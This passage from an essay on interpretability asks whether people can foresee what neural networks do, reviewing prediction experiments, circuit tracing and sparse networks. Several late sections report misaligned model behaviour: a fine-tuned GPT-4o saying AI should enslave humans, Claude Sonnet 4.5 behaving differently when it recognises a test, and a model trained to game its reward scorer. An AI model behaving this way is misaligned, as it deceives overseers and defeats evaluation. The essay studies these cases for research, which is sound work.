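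Duede's clearest example comes from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians describe knots with both geometric and algebraic quantities, and they suspected that the two kinds were connected. Davies and colleagues trained a network to predict an algebraic quantity called the signature from a knot's geometric quantities. The network was right about 78 percent of the time, far too often to be chance. The researchers then measured how strongly each geometric quantity affected the predictions and found that three mattered most. Mathematicians used these three to define a new quantity, the natural slope, and conjectured how it relates to the signature. They found counterexamples to the first version of the conjecture, corrected it, and proved the result. The proof does not mention the network, so mathematicians can check the proof without understanding the network.

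In the natural sciences, an experiment can verify a network's suggestion, as a proof can in mathematics. In 2020, researchers at MIT trained a network on about 2,300 molecules to predict which ones stop the bacterium *E. coli* from growing. They then applied it to a library of about 6,000 compounds. It ranked halicin highly, a compound that other scientists had studied as a treatment for diabetes and whose structure differs from that of most antibiotics. Halicin killed several dangerous kinds of bacteria in the laboratory and cleared infections in mice. These experiments would have been just as convincing if the researchers had chosen halicin at random.

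The network's prediction did not explain why halicin kills bacteria. The researchers had to run separate experiments, which indicated that halicin disrupts the electrical and chemical gradient across the bacterial membrane. Duede's argument therefore shows that scientists can make well-supported discoveries with networks they do not understand, but not that the networks themselves give scientists understanding.

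It also assumes that someone will check the result independently before relying on it. A chemist can test a molecule in a dish, but when a network predicts that a healthy patient will probably develop schizophrenia, a doctor may have to decide what to do long before anyone can check. Sullivan, in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, accepts that when a mistake could do more harm, scientists need stronger outside evidence for the network and need to know more about how it works.

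## Whether people can foresee what a network will do

A doctor who must act on a network's prediction before anyone can check it would be safer if she knew roughly what the network predicts for different kinds of patient. De Regt and Dieks's test of intelligibility requires the same rough foresight, without exact calculation. Researchers can test for it experimentally by showing people some inputs, asking what the model will do with them, and then running the model to check their answers.

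### Scoring the predictions

In a forward test, people see a new input and predict the model's output. In a counterfactual test, they see an input and the model's output for it, and predict what the model will do after someone changes the input. Researchers who want to know whether an explanation helps collect the predictions twice. In the version that *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes, the predictor first sees the original question, the model's answer and the changed question, and then sees them again with an explanation of the answer. The score is

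gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) scores an explanation by dividing the gain it brings in correct predictions by the largest gain possible. Suppose people predict what a bank's network will do with 100 altered loan applications, and get 60 right without an explanation and 70 with one. (The numbers are invented.) The gain is 10 points out of a possible 40, so the explanation would score 25 percent. If the bank also has an additive model, and an explanation raises the number people get right from 90 to 94, the gain is only 4 points out of a possible 10, but that explanation would score 40 percent. People can foresee far more of what the additive model does, with or without an explanation. De Regt and Dieks's test is about how much people can foresee, which the gain doesn't measure because it includes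 only what the explanation added.

A person can also score well while knowing nothing about the network. If the network is right about 90 percent of loans, someone good at judging loans can predict most of its decisions. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, prevented this by choosing equal numbers of cases that their models got right and wrong. In their forward test, they also showed people explanations for different cases from the ones they asked about, because some explanations give away the output.

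### The price of an apartment

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested the common belief that people can better foresee what a model will do when it is small and its workings are visible. Their four experiments, with 3,800 people, used linear models that predicted New York apartment prices. Some participants had a model with two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others had one with eight. In each group, some saw the numbers by which the model multiplied its inputs, and the rest saw only its predictions. The two models gave the same rounded predictions for ordinary apartments.

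People who could see the workings of the two-input model were the best at guessing its predictions. People who could see the workings of the eight-input model were the worst, behind even those who saw no workings. The researchers had not planned this last comparison, but they found the same pattern in two experiments. A transparent model's predictions can therefore be harder to guess than those of a model whose workings are hidden. The transparent model in this case had only eight terms, while Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model has 56.

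Participants also had to notice when the model was wrong. The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced the apartment far too high. Everyone with a model overestimated the price, and people who could see the model's workings corrected it less than people who could not. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers had distracted them from the odd layout. In another experiment, the difference almost disappeared among participants who saw a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual.

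The pneumonia researchers, by contrast, found errors because they could read their model. But they were experts looking for errors, and they asked doctors about what they found, while the apartment hunters were lay people trying to estimate a price. Seeing a model's workings seems to help people who check them against what they know, but it can hinder people who are busy with another task.

### Explaining networks to students

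Hase and Bansal tested explanations of neural networks on 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One network judged whether film reviews were positive, and another used a table of personal details to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The students saw one of five kinds of explanation:

- LIME approximates the network near one input with a linear model, and shows the weights of a few words or details.
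- Anchor gives a condition, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the output will very probably stay the same.
- Prototype shows the most similar example stored in a network that classifies things by similarity.
- Decision Boundary shows a series of small edits that changes the output.
- Composite combines all four.

Without explanations, students predicted 63 to 71 percent of the outputs correctly. The table shows how many percentage points they gained with each kind of explanation. It groups the same predictions twice, once by type of data and once by type of test.

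| Explanation | Reviews | Personal details | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1 | 11 | 6 | 5 |
| Anchor | 2 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Prototype | 4 | 2 | −3 | 10 |
| Decision Boundary | −2 | 5 | −1 | 2 |
| Composite | 4 | 0 | −2 | 7 |

Most of these figures could be off by about ten points either way. Only LIME's 11 and Prototype's 10 are statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about one significant result in twenty comparisons. The study is therefore weak evidence that any particular method works, and better evidence that none of them works very well.

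An explanation can be correct about one case and still not help people foresee the next. For example, a network classified the review "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as the condition for that result. The altered review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed other words too. The condition no longer held, so students could not use it to predict what the network would do.

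People do better with some learned rules. In 2018 Stephen Muggleton and his colleagues tested Michie's ultra-strong level of learning, in which a program teaches people what it has learned. Their participants could not learn a concept from examples, but could apply it to new cases after reading a program's learned definition. In a companion experiment, people found programs harder to understand when they contained invented concepts without meaningful names. Lun Ai, Muggleton and others later taught people learned rules for simple games. People who read rules of manageable complexity played better than those who had taught themselves, but people who read overly complex rules played worse. All these programs were short pieces of logic, so the experiments show how much a readable description can help, but not that researchers can get one from a large network.

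### Language models that explain themselves

A language model can produce a plain-English explanation of its own answer. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested whether such explanations help people predict the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4. Their 28 participants saw a yes-or-no question and the model's answer, then predicted its answer to a related question, first without seeing its explanation and then after seeing it.

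Accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, about 15 more correct answers in 700. People did best when the explanation stated a rule that also applied to the new question, and badly when the new question changed a condition the explanation had not mentioned. A persuasive detail could also mislead them. After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one participant concluded that the model would answer that police officers are in danger, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

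Other researchers use AI models instead of people to make the predictions, which lets them test far more cases. Mayne and colleagues tested the explanations of 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differ in one or two details. Five models, some of them among the 18, predicted the yes-or-no decisions. The explanations raised accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points, or 11 to 37 percent of the possible improvement. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations other models wrote for it, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that a model's own explanations contain some information about it that an outsider lacks.

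But 5 to 15 percent of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, a car could stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports less encouraging results for unusual behaviour and mistakes in response to open-ended requests. Explanations from two models did not help five AI predictors. Training the models to explain themselves better helped the weak predictors but hurt the strong ones, because the new explanations were specific and confident but often wrong. The two studies used different models as well as different cases, so we can't be sure why their results differ. It would be unfortunate if explanations helped mainly with routine decisions, since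 people most need warning of the unusual ones.

We can't assume that people would predict as well as AI predictors do. When Hong and Roth gave the same questions to people and an AI judge, the two sets of predictions agreed only about 60 percent of the time. The explanations also helped AI judges far more than they helped people.

Newer models often write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and these look easier to follow than a short explanation. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) describes a test in which 80 people read such texts and, for each of 50 steps, chose which of four earlier steps had really influenced it. They did little better than guessing, so people can understand every sentence of a model's reasoning and still be wrong about which sentences influenced later ones.

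### Predicting from beliefs and preferences

People usually predict one another's actions from beliefs and desires, and rarely by thinking about brain cells. For example, they expect a friend who believes it will rain to take an umbrella. Some philosophers hold that a system has beliefs and desires if people can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it has them and acts rationally. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) test whether such predictions work for language models, but leave the philosophers' claim open.

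Researchers gave language models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and how a social science experiment will turn out. They asked the models for 16 judgements and decisions about each case. They used some of the answers to infer the model's degree of belief, a single number between 0 and 1, and then used that number to predict the other answers.

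For example, suppose a model assigns a 40 percent probability to kidney disease, and a doctor tells it that missing a case is twice as bad as an unnecessary test. The expected harm is then 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 without the test and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 with it. Anyone who attributes that belief to the model and expects it to follow the doctor's instruction will predict that it recommends the test. The model should also accept a bet that wins two points if the patient has the disease and loses one if not, because both the test and the bet are worthwhile when the probability of disease is above one third.

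Smolin and Wilder's predictions ranked two differing cases correctly about 80 to 95 percent of the time for the most capable models, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models, which often acted only at a higher level of certainty when the same decision was posed as a bet. For the best models, asking only for a probability gave over 90 percent of the predictive power of using all the other answers.

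This is encouraging for anyone who wants to foresee a model's decisions without studying its weights. However, these predictions came from a fitted formula, and people might not do as well. The method also covers only single decisions about yes-or-no facts. Moreover, a belief may be more a feature of one conversation than of the model. In two models that Smolin and Wilder examined, about half of the variation in the probabilities the model gave for the same case depended on which line of reasoning it had happened to produce first.

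Preferences are harder for people to guess. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) had 300 people make economic choices and then predict what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a user. Participants earned a bonus for accurate predictions. The table gives the averages for five of the problems.

| Problem | People's own choice | Prediction for GPT-4o | GPT-4o |
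|---|---|---|---|
| Share 100 tokens with a stranger | Give 27 | Give 32 | Gave 49 |
| Bet some of 100 tokens, with a 35% chance of tripling the stake | Bet 32 | Bet 36 | Bet 12 |
| Bet some of 200 tokens, with a 50% chance of getting back 2.5 times the stake | Bet 92 | Bet 97 | Bet 123 |
| Cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting | 57% | 51% | 10% |
| Guess two thirds of the average guess, from 0 to 100 | 51 | 49 | 24 |

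On every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Individuals also tended to predict that the model would choose what they had chosen themselves. People who used AI more were no more accurate. In a follow-up, 300 other participants predicted people's choices much better than the first group had predicted GPT-4o's.

Words like "generous" and "cautious" are also a poor guide to this model's behavior. GPT-4o gave away more than people did but cooperated far less, and it was more cautious than people in one bet and bolder in the other. He and colleagues warn that newer models may behave more as people expect. They think people are more likely to keep projecting their own preferences onto models, because people with different preferences will still have to predict the same model.

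### From one answer to the next

Most users learn what a model can do by trying it. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of how people generalise from a model's performance on one question to another. Each person estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw whether it had answered a different question correctly, and could then revise the estimate. Seeing a model fail at chemistry, for instance, tends to lower people's confidence that it can answer a question about metabolism.

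These inferences would be sensible about a person but can be wrong about a model. After seeing Llama-2 solve a problem about saving and spending, people became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, which it then got wrong. People can even be worse off relying on a more capable model. Imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not elementary calculus. Someone who sees the second model solve an advanced problem may trust it with elementary calculus too.

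Vafa and colleagues found signs of this when they scored eight real models on how well people's expectations matched the models' answers. GPT-4 came first when mistakes and missed opportunities mattered equally, but last when users would rely on a model only if they were 99 percent sure it would answer correctly. The gap in the second case was small (GPT-4 scored 0.379 and the best model 0.392), and the researchers estimated people's expectations with a fitted model instead of asking about every pair of questions. All eight models are now old, but *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) still treats uneven reliability as a central problem for users, because small changes in wording or format can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

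### A surprise about character

Experts can also fail to foresee what a network will do. Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained it further, on examples of code with security flaws. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026, first released in 2025) reports that the resulting model wrote insecure code over 80 percent of the time, as one would expect. But it also gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 percent of a set of questions unrelated to code, including that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers to these questions.

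Before publishing, the team asked researchers who did not know the result what they expected, and they did not expect it. Owain Evans, who led the work, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he knew of no theory that had predicted it. Some people said afterwards that the result was obvious, but *On Emergent Misalignment*, an online commentary, replies that most of them were misremembering what they had thought before. Hindsight bias, one of Trout's reasons for distrusting the sense of understanding, would produce this reaction.

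Evans described the survey as small, and the result attracted attention because it was surprising, so we can't infer from it how often researchers correctly predict the effects of fine-tuning. But the result does show that people who know a model's architecture and training method can fail to predict a large change in its behaviour. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, took the result as a sign that researchers don't understand language models well enough to foresee what fine-tuning will do.

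In retrospect, people can make sense of the result by thinking about character. An assistant that slips flaws into someone's code without warning is behaving maliciously, and training may have strengthened malice in general instead of one bad habit. Betley and colleagues tested this idea by changing the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a good reason, such as a class on computer security. Training on those examples did not have the same effect. A person could have foreseen this difference by thinking about character, but not by looking only at the code.

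A model's character gives only a rough forecast of its behaviour, though. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), two models can give bad answers equally often but misbehave in different ways. A network's internal activations may allow more detailed forecasts. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations on a question before fine-tuning could help predict how badly it would answer afterwards. But a researcher who forecasts this way relies on a calculation, so she does not yet have the foresight that de Regt and Dieks describe.

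### Teaching people a network's concepts

Schrödinger complained that matrix mechanics could not be pictured, and Pauli answered that physicists would get used to it. People may likewise learn to foresee more of what a network does. Lisa Schut and her colleagues tried this in 2025 with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. They searched its activations for concepts and kept those that were missing from human games and that another network could learn from examples.

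Four grandmasters then tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated these concepts, studied the moves AlphaZero preferred, and tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often at the end than at the start. With only four players, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the concepts and how much from practice. But the players learned to anticipate some of the network's moves from examples alone, without a description of its computation or a name for what they had learned. We would expect this if intelligibility depends on users' skills as well as on the model.

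Few people have a grandmaster's background, and examples are a slow way to pass on an idea. John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim therefore proposed in 2025 that people and machines should share new words. Existing words may not fit a machine's concepts, much as "heat" covered both temperature and energy until physicists separated them. A good word would be detailed enough to be useful and general enough to apply in many situations.

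As a demonstration, Hewitt and others taught a language model new words for the length and variety of its answers, without changing the rest of the model. This shows that a model can learn a word for something people already have in mind. Teaching people a word for something only the model distinguishes is harder, because someone has to find examples from which people can learn to use it correctly. In later work, the researchers found words that people would consider unrelated but that had similar effects on a model. So even when a model offers a synonym for a new word, people can't assume they know what the new word means. They could check by using the new word to predict the model's behaviour.

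### How much people think they understand

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. After writing out step by step how the devices worked, most participants rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was stronger for how things work than for procedures or for facts such as the names of capital cities. People can easily tell whether they know a capital's name, but they may not notice a gap in an explanation until they have to give it.

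Michael Chromik and his colleagues found a similar effect in 2021. People without technical training who studied explanations of a model's individual predictions thought they understood the model as a whole, but became less sure when the researchers tested their understanding.

The prediction experiments fit this pattern. When Hong and Roth showed participants GPT-4's explanations, the participants' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose by only two percentage points. In Hase and Bansal's study, students rated how well each explanation showed why the network had given its output, and these ratings did not predict whether they would get the next question right. They gave some of the highest ratings to the combined explanations, which did not clearly help them predict the network's output.

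Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026), in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, accordingly warn that finding an explanation clear does not prove that one has understood it. Rozenblit and Keil's experiment also suggests an easy precaution. Before asking users to rate how well they understand a network, one could have them predict what it will do in a few unfamiliar cases and tell them how they did.

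## How much of a large network has been explained so far

Nanda and colleagues could predict how damage would affect their addition network because they had decoded nearly all of it. Nobody has decoded a commercial language model that thoroughly, but researchers have traced how such models arrive at particular words and have trained small language models that are easier to trace.

### Tracing one word with a stand-in

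In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic published a method called circuit tracing. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains how it works, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's small commercial model.

A language model takes in and produces tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its attention layers carry information from one token to another. Other layers, made of units, process the information at each token, and many of these units are polysemantic. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a replacement model that uses features instead of these units. They train a network similar to a sparse autoencoder to reproduce what each layer of units adds, using only a few features at a time. Each feature takes its input from one layer but can contribute to that layer and all later ones,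 which shortens the paths researchers have to follow. The largest version for Haiku had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active per token.

The replacement is not very accurate by itself. Ameisen and colleagues tested replacements for a smaller, 18-layer model on tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence. The best replacement predicted the same token as the original about half the time.

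To study a single prompt, the researchers correct the replacement model by adding back its error at each layer and copying the attention from the original model. The corrected model then gives exactly the same output as the original for that prompt. This match is not evidence that the two models work the same way, because the corrections guarantee it.

The researchers then draw a graph of how the active features influence one another and the output. The strength of each link is

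influence = activation of the first feature × weight between the two features.

Suppose a feature for Texas has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin". It contributes 2. If a feature for capitals contributes another 1.2, the "Austin" feature receives 3.2 in total, and becomes active if this is above its threshold. (The numbers are invented.)

The graph for even a short prompt can contain millions of links. Removing the least influential features typically leaves a tenth of them and loses about 20 percent of the behaviour explained. The researchers then group features with similar roles by hand. Finally, they suppress or activate a group in the original model and check whether the effects match what the graph implies.

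### From Dallas to Austin

When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, it answers "Austin". It might have memorised this, or it might first identify the state as Texas. Lindsey and colleagues found signs of both. In their attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features that promote naming a capital to activate features that promote "Austin". There are also direct links from Dallas to "Austin".

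The table shows what happened when the researchers changed these features in Haiku itself.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress the Dallas features | The Texas features weaken, the features for naming a capital hardly change, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress the features for the word "capital" | The features for naming a capital weaken, and the Texas features hardly change |
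| Suppress the features for naming a capital | The model gives an answer that is not a capital |
| Replace the Texas features with California features | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The researchers had found the California features by tracing the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas. The last test is the most convincing, because we wouldn't expect a model that had only memorised "Austin" to switch to Sacramento. People who know the route can also predict this result without calculating anything, so this small part of Haiku is intelligible to them in de Regt and Dieks's sense.

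Arithmetic is harder to predict. To add 36 and 59, Haiku uses one set of features to estimate that the sum is roughly 92 and another to work out that 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5. Together these give 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the 6, the model answered 98, which ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 is 12, but the model answered 91. Haiku does use two routes, but people can't rely on this account to predict its exact answer.

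### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This rough figure depends on their own sense of understanding, which Trout would distrust. The interventions are better evidence, but the researchers chose to publish successes, and even in these cases they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic says in its summary for general readers that the fraction is small even for short, simple prompts.

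The method also takes attention as given, so a graph can show that information about Dallas reached the end of the sentence, but not why the model moved it there. For some prompts, that is the main question. Researchers have since extended the method to attention, but the computation is usually spread over many parts of the attention layers, so the results are seldom simple.

The replacement may also compute its output differently from the original. Ameisen and colleagues asked a model to complete an analogy that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and Copenhagen with a missing word. A replacement whose features each covered one layer contained a chain of seven steps, all Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduced the chain to features in the first layer, which is much easier to read. But if the original model builds up the signal step by step, the shorter account is wrong about how it works.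 When the researchers made the same change to a model and to its corrected replacement, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged over the layers that followed.

Each graph also explains only one token, which is enough for "Austin", but many behaviours take a whole paragraph. Barez and colleagues note that in many studies, researchers treat the next token as a sign of the whole behaviour, for example by taking a "yes" to mean that a model will go along with a harmful request. Tracing can sometimes reach beyond the next token. When Haiku wrote a couplet that rhymes "grab it" with "rabbit", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break before the second line. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They found such planning features in only about half of the poems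 they examined, and nobody has traced a long argument or a conversation in this way.

Cost limits the method too. Barez and colleagues give a formula for the number of parameters in a full set of cross-layer features:

N = e × d² × (L² + 3L) / 2

L is the number of layers in the network, d is the number of activations each layer passes on, and e is the number of features per activation. If d and L both double, N grows about sixteenfold, while the network grows only about eightfold. Building the features for a model with 9 billion parameters took about 3,844 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. Barez and colleagues found few later studies that use the method, and they suspect this is because it is so hard to apply at scale.

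The Jacobian lens, a newer technique published by Wes Gurnee and others in 2026, is simpler to read. Researchers calculate how a small change in a layer's activations would affect what the model writes from that point on, averaged over many prompts. They can then list the words that the current activations make more likely, including words the model may not write until later. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lists were most informative between about 38 and 92 percent of the way through the layers. According to Barez and colleagues, the lens has helped researchers study planning and multi-step reasoning. However, it works on single tokens, so "photo" could mean photographs or be the start of "photoperiodism". The lists also show what the model is disposed to write about without showing how one idea led to the next.

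### Networks with few connections

OpenAI has tried making networks that are easier to decode. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code and forced most of their weights to be zero by keeping only the largest weights in each part of the network after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each unit had only a few connections.

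They then chose 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a piece of text in a program should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it when every other activation in the network was fixed at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary network that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later in the network, attention uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, and that value determines the closing mark. The model could still do the task when everything else was frozen, and removing this circuit severely damaged its performance.

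Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A list inside another list has two opening brackets, so after ten tokens the average is 2/10 = 0.2, and the model correctly closes both. A single list gives 1/10 = 0.1, and the model closes one. (The numbers are again invented.)

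Anyone who knows this can see how to fool the model. If the inner list is very long, the average falls below the threshold (after 40 tokens it would be only 0.05), and the model omits the second bracket. A stray opening bracket in an earlier comment should have the opposite effect. Gao and colleagues tried both tricks, and they worked. Long lists also fooled ordinary networks of similar ability, although nobody had decoded those. This is some of the best evidence that knowing a mechanism helps people foresee what a language model will do, because the researchers predicted mistakes they would otherwise have had little reason to look for.

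In a network of a given size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Making the network larger while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improved both, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the leading models. Each of the three circuits that the researchers studied closely took about a day's work to decode, and they picked those three because the circuits looked simple.

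They hope to use sparse networks to study ordinary ones. In a first attempt, they trained a sparse network alongside an ordinary one and translated between their activations at each layer. When they changed the sparse network's record of a quotation mark from double to single and carried the change over to the ordinary network, that network became much more likely to write a single mark. A similar experiment with colons had a weaker effect.

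*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) looks for explanations of single weights. It found that a substantial share of the non-zero weights in sparse networks had their own explanations, far more than in an ordinary language model used for comparison.

### Features that change and circuits that fall short

When researchers train a sparse autoencoder twice on the same activations, from different random starts, often fewer than half of the features are the same. The features in a circuit diagram are therefore less definite than the parts of an engine. Barez and colleagues report that common features with a clear meaning tend to come back, while rare ones vary a great deal.

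An autoencoder can go wrong on the pentagon of five features because B and E together, each at strength 1, look just like A at strength 0.62. The autoencoder's penalty is proportional to total strength, which is 2 for the true description (B and E) and 0.62 for the false one (A), so training favours the false one. Mathematicians can prove that a method of this kind will recover the right features when their directions are nearly at right angles, but Barez and colleagues think that the features of large language models probably overlap too much for that proof to apply.

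Features also depend on the texts researchers use to find them. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature for refusing requests that researchers had found in chat conversations. It did not carry over when they gave the same model ordinary web text.

Circuits have a similar problem. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the variation in a behaviour, partly because networks often have several routes to the same output. They recommend measuring how far a circuit is necessary and how far it is sufficient:

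necessity = 1 − (performance without the circuit / normal performance)

sufficiency = performance with only the circuit / normal performance

For example, suppose a network gets 90 percent of a set of questions right normally, 18 percent without the circuit, and 63 percent with only the circuit. Necessity is then 0.8 and sufficiency 0.7. The circuit clearly matters, but so do other parts of the network.

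These two measures are part of a wider scheme. Barez and colleagues propose that researchers report how their method does on five standards, including those it does badly on. The last column applies each standard to the bracket circuit.

| Standard | What it asks | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do a method's scores match the real effect of each part? | Suppress each part and compare the effect with its score |
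| Completeness | How much of the behaviour does the account cover? | Count the lists on which the circuit makes a difference |
| Stability | Does the result survive changes that shouldn't matter? | Repeat the search from a new random start |
| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | Remove the circuit, then everything else, and check other tasks |
| Human interpretability | Can people use the account? | Ask programmers which lists will fool the model |

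The last standard includes prediction tests like the one Hase and Bansal ran. It is also the most expensive, because it needs people. Lee and colleagues similarly say that researchers should make claims that a test could refute, get the same result when they repeat the work, and be able to predict failures that nobody has seen yet. The bracket study meets the first and last of these unusually well.

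### Several explanations for one network

Even an explanation that passes its tests may not be the only one that does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions, whose inputs and outputs are true or false. The networks were so small that the researchers could list and test every candidate explanation. Different circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and one circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms could also match the network's inner workings in tests that changed its activations, and a single algorithm could match different parts of the same network.

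If a network contains two copies of a circuit and either is enough to produce the right answer, two researchers could each isolate a different copy and show that it is sufficient. A single unit can also be explained in two ways. If its output is high only when both of its inputs are high, it computes "and" when "high" means true, but "or" when "high" means false, because its output is then false only when both inputs are false. A researcher can't decide between these readings by measuring the unit alone.

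One answer is that such results refute only the idea that each network has one true description. Two different descriptions can both help people pass de Regt and Dieks's test. Physicists could describe atoms with either matrices or waves and still understand them. Likewise, anyone who keeps track of what "high" means in each reading of the unit will predict the same behaviour from both. Williams and colleagues, who doubt that networks have one correct division into parts, could welcome the result.

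The other answer is that non-uniqueness does threaten intelligibility, because explanations that fit every test so far may predict different results in the next case. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model trained on texts in which all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. A unit that makes the model choose a masculine word might respond to doctors or to men. Both accounts fit every training example, but only the first implies that the model will use a masculine word for a female doctor. Someone who picked the wrong account would feel that she understood the model but would make wrong predictions about it, and on Strevens's view she would not understand it at all.

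The right answer depends on whether the rival explanations ever lead to different predictions. If they don't, choosing between them is like choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Otherwise, someone can look for a case where the predictions differ, such as a sentence about a female doctor. The results of Méloux and colleagues are worrying mainly because the usual tests failed to distinguish between the explanations even in networks small enough for the researchers to check every candidate. Nobody can list all the rival explanations for a large network, so nobody knows which further tests would be needed.

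Research on small networks also shows how such disputes can develop. In 2023 Chughtai and colleagues explained how networks learn group operations, a family of calculations that includes addition modulo 113. The next year, Stander and colleagues argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025 Wu and colleagues found that both were incomplete and gave a broader account that included them. Science often involves this kind of revision, and the third explanation is presumably better than the first, but it took several teams about two years to reach it on networks far simpler than Haiku.

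### Complete explanations or useful ones

Researchers disagree about what to aim for, given how little they have explained. Neel Nanda, first author on the study that decoded the addition network, and others argued in 2025 that full understanding is not necessary. According to Barez and colleagues, this pragmatic camp wants researchers to pick tasks that resemble the problems future models will pose, and to use whatever method works, even if it doesn't involve looking inside the network.

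For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when it recognised signs that someone was testing it. Researchers used a direction in its activations to suppress this recognition, then observed how the model behaved. They did not need to know how the model recognised a test to do this.

A partial explanation can also correct a natural guess about why a model gave an answer. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in the program that scored its answers. One flaw was that the program gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate. When asked for the best ingredient to put in soup, the model answered "chocolate". This answer came mostly from features that respond to recipes in general, although one might have guessed that it came from features for the program's biases. Those bias features were active in every conversation, including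 this one, and suppressing them changed the answer to "vegetables".

Leo Gao, the first author of the work on sparse networks, defends the more ambitious aim of a complete account. Supporters of this aim argue that partial understanding can't rule out dangerous behaviour that nobody has found. Barez and colleagues point out that if researchers examine 30 percent of a network's computation and find no circuit for deception, there may still be one in the other 70 percent. They recommend that researchers say how much they examined and claim only that they found no such circuit there.

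This seems to be the main disagreement, and each side is right about a different kind of claim. Researchers can show that a network does something in a certain way by decoding only the relevant part, as they did with the capital of Texas, but to show that it never does something they must account for everything that could produce it, and no present method comes close to that for a large model. The pragmatists reply that waiting for such a method could delay useful systems for a long time, and that developers can combine partial explanations with ordinary tests of behaviour.

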